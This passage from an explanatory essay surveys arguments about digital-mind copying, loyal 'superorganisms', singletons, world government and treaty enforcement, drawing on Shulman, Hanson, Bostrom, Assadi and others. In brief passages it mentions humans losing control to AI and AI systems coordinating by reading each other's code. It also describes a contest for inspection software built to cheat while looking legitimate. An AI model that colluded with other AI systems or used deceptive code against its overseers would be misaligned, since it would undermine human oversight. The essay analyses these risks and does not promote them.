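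The same loyalty could help rivals keep treaties. Two superorganisms could send joint teams of their copies to check for forbidden weapons or illegal copying. The inspectors could send only short public messages and would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so neither side could use what its inspectors learned to plan an attack. Shulman thinks many superorganisms could combine this way into a singleton. It could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, and might assign a loyal copy to watch every other resident.

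Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that species and human organizations usually share values closely only on small scales. If copies learned different jobs, it might be impossible to combine their skills in one mind, so a superorganism that kept resetting its members to a common version would innovate less. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits at lower cost. An em could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware, without special loyalty to a group.

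If Hanson is right, superorganisms might be somewhat larger than today's organizations but would not take over the world through efficiency alone. His objections are weaker against the military danger, because a superorganism that innovated slowly could still win a war if it accepted losses that its enemies would not.

### Why restraint in one country may fail

The country that charged $200 for each copy failed to protect incomes because its neighbour charged less. Bostrom makes a similar argument for a singleton, which would have no outside rivals. He argues that a country that sacrifices output to protect valued ways of life must eventually give up that policy or become insignificant beside its rivals.

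How quickly a country falls behind depends on how much its policy slows its growth. If the policy lowers its growth rate by a tenth, a rival that started at the same size will be twice as large as the country by the time the rival has doubled ten times. That would take 200 years if economies doubled every 20 years, as the world economy does now, but only ten months in an em economy that doubled every month. If the policy lowers the growth rate by a hundredth, the rival must double 100 times to get that far ahead.

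A hundred doublings would multiply output by about 10^30, so physical limits might stop growth before then. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest against costly policies. A country might be able to keep a small subsidy, like the one for complete uploads, for as long as growth lasted, if being somewhat smaller than its rivals did not expose it to conquest.

Bostrom's singleton could be, for example, a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. It could tax some kinds of agent, ban a few of the most dangerous and otherwise interfere little. To keep control across space, it could send out only colonists that wanted to obey its basic laws and would build the same desire into their descendants. It might have to postpone most settlement until it could do this reliably.

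Tomasik (2013) reports in *The Future of Darwinism* that Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. But Bostrom (2006) writes in *What is a singleton?* that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

### Will the world coordinate?

Assadi considers three things that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a lasting advantage for defence. The first two would count as singletons under Bostrom's broad definition, if the coordination was stable. Assadi's main addition is therefore the defensive advantage, which could let a community ignore its rivals.

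The largest political units have grown from small bands to states and superpowers, which suggests that a world government could be next, though no state has ever ruled the world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life.

States could create a world government voluntarily by giving more power to existing international organizations. Most of these currently cannot use force. For example, if the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a country is trying to build nuclear weapons, it can withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but it cannot make the country stop.

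Conquest could also keep a surplus from being competed away. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 to about 15 per cent. A similar burst of growth might take a country that now has 15 per cent to 95 per cent. Even that might not be enough for conquest. North Korea's output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

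People also sometimes cooperate without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers caught and dealt with cheats themselves. Countries have also agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. A limit on copying would be harder to enforce than either agreement, because agents can be copied on any sufficiently powerful computer.

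Agreements often fail because each side hides information about its strength or cannot prove that it will keep its word. Reliable lie detectors might help with the first problem. Countries could make their promises more credible by depositing money that they would lose if they broke the treaty. If secret copying would earn a country $200 for each of a million copies, the deposit would have to exceed $200 million even if inspectors were certain to detect the cheating. Whoever held the money would also have to be strong enough to refuse to return it to a country that cheated.

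Rivals might build robots together to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the design. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest to write nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate but helped a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could claim to have dismantled weapons it still had.

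Some writers expect AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by reading each other's code. Assadi doubts this because systems like today's might understand their own workings no better than people understand their own brains. Technology might also improve deception more than transparency.

If defence became much easier than attack, communities could protect their ways of life without any agreement. Before ocean travel improved, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean were safe from farmers because farmers could not reach them. The strategy-stealing assumption suggests that a future group might compete as hard as its rivals until it was secure, and only then live as it wished. Such a community would still need to limit copying among its own members to avoid subsistence.

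Assadi combines the three possibilities into a minimum probability that competition determines the future:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

If these three probabilities are 70, 60 and 50 per cent, their product is 21 per cent. It falls below 1 per cent if the last is 2 per cent instead, or if all three are 20 per cent. Assadi does not defend particular numbers, but argues that only someone very confident about the future could dismiss the danger. The result has to be lower if humans might first die out or lose control to AI.

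The formula also leaves out anything else that could prevent such a future, so the true probability could be lower than the product. For example, a valued way of life that takes almost no resources to maintain may survive until growth ends without any of the three protections.

### The dangers of central control

A singleton strong enough to control evolution could also be a tyranny. Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian governments have trouble replacing their leaders. To keep up with freer countries, they must expose possible successors to those countries' ideas, which can weaken the successors' faith in the system. A world government would have no freer countries to keep up with. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that it could let science and the economy stagnate, and might be more stable as a result.

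People could not escape such a government by moving abroad, as an essay for the Cato Institute points out. Even a small risk of tyranny also adds up over time. If a world government had a one in a thousand chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance over a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and says that even if a singleton is eventually necessary, what people should promote now is a separate question.

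Well-meaning governments can stagnate too. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that large software systems and legal codes become more tangled and harder to change with age. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Industries with many firms keep improving, but Hanson finds much less innovation in industries that a few firms dominate. A world government would have no competitors to replace it if it decayed. These comparisons do not prove that it would decay, and Hanson asks whether a simple system with few connections between its parts might avoid the problem.

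More effective government would not remove the danger. Hanson has long promoted *futarchy*, in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets select the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he warns that a world government run this way might effectively pursue the wrong goal. If its goal was to preserve itself and please its residents, it might suppress every rival while the population slowly shrank to nothing. Tomasik adds that ending competition might not end suffering, since a unified civilization could run simulations of evolving creatures that suffer as animals do now.

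Carlsmith likewise worries that people who campaign for their favourite form of central control may get a much worse version. He also thinks controlling competition would take great foresight, because new conflicts can arise within any system.

Bostrom argues that a singleton could allow experiments because it could intervene if they went wrong. That works for changes people can see and reverse, but they might not be able to detect or undo secret copying. Officials might have to inspect every powerful computer to enforce even a simple copying fee, so a government with few laws could still need intrusive surveillance.

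Assadi suggests that it may be better to promote coordination among many powers than a world government. Independent countries could still try different policies and offer refuge to each other's citizens, provided that they all enforced the limits on copying. They could later lower the fee for copying if it was too high, but if it was too low, they could not return to a smaller population without deleting minds or waiting for them to end. This favours strict limits at first, but only if people keep the power to relax them.
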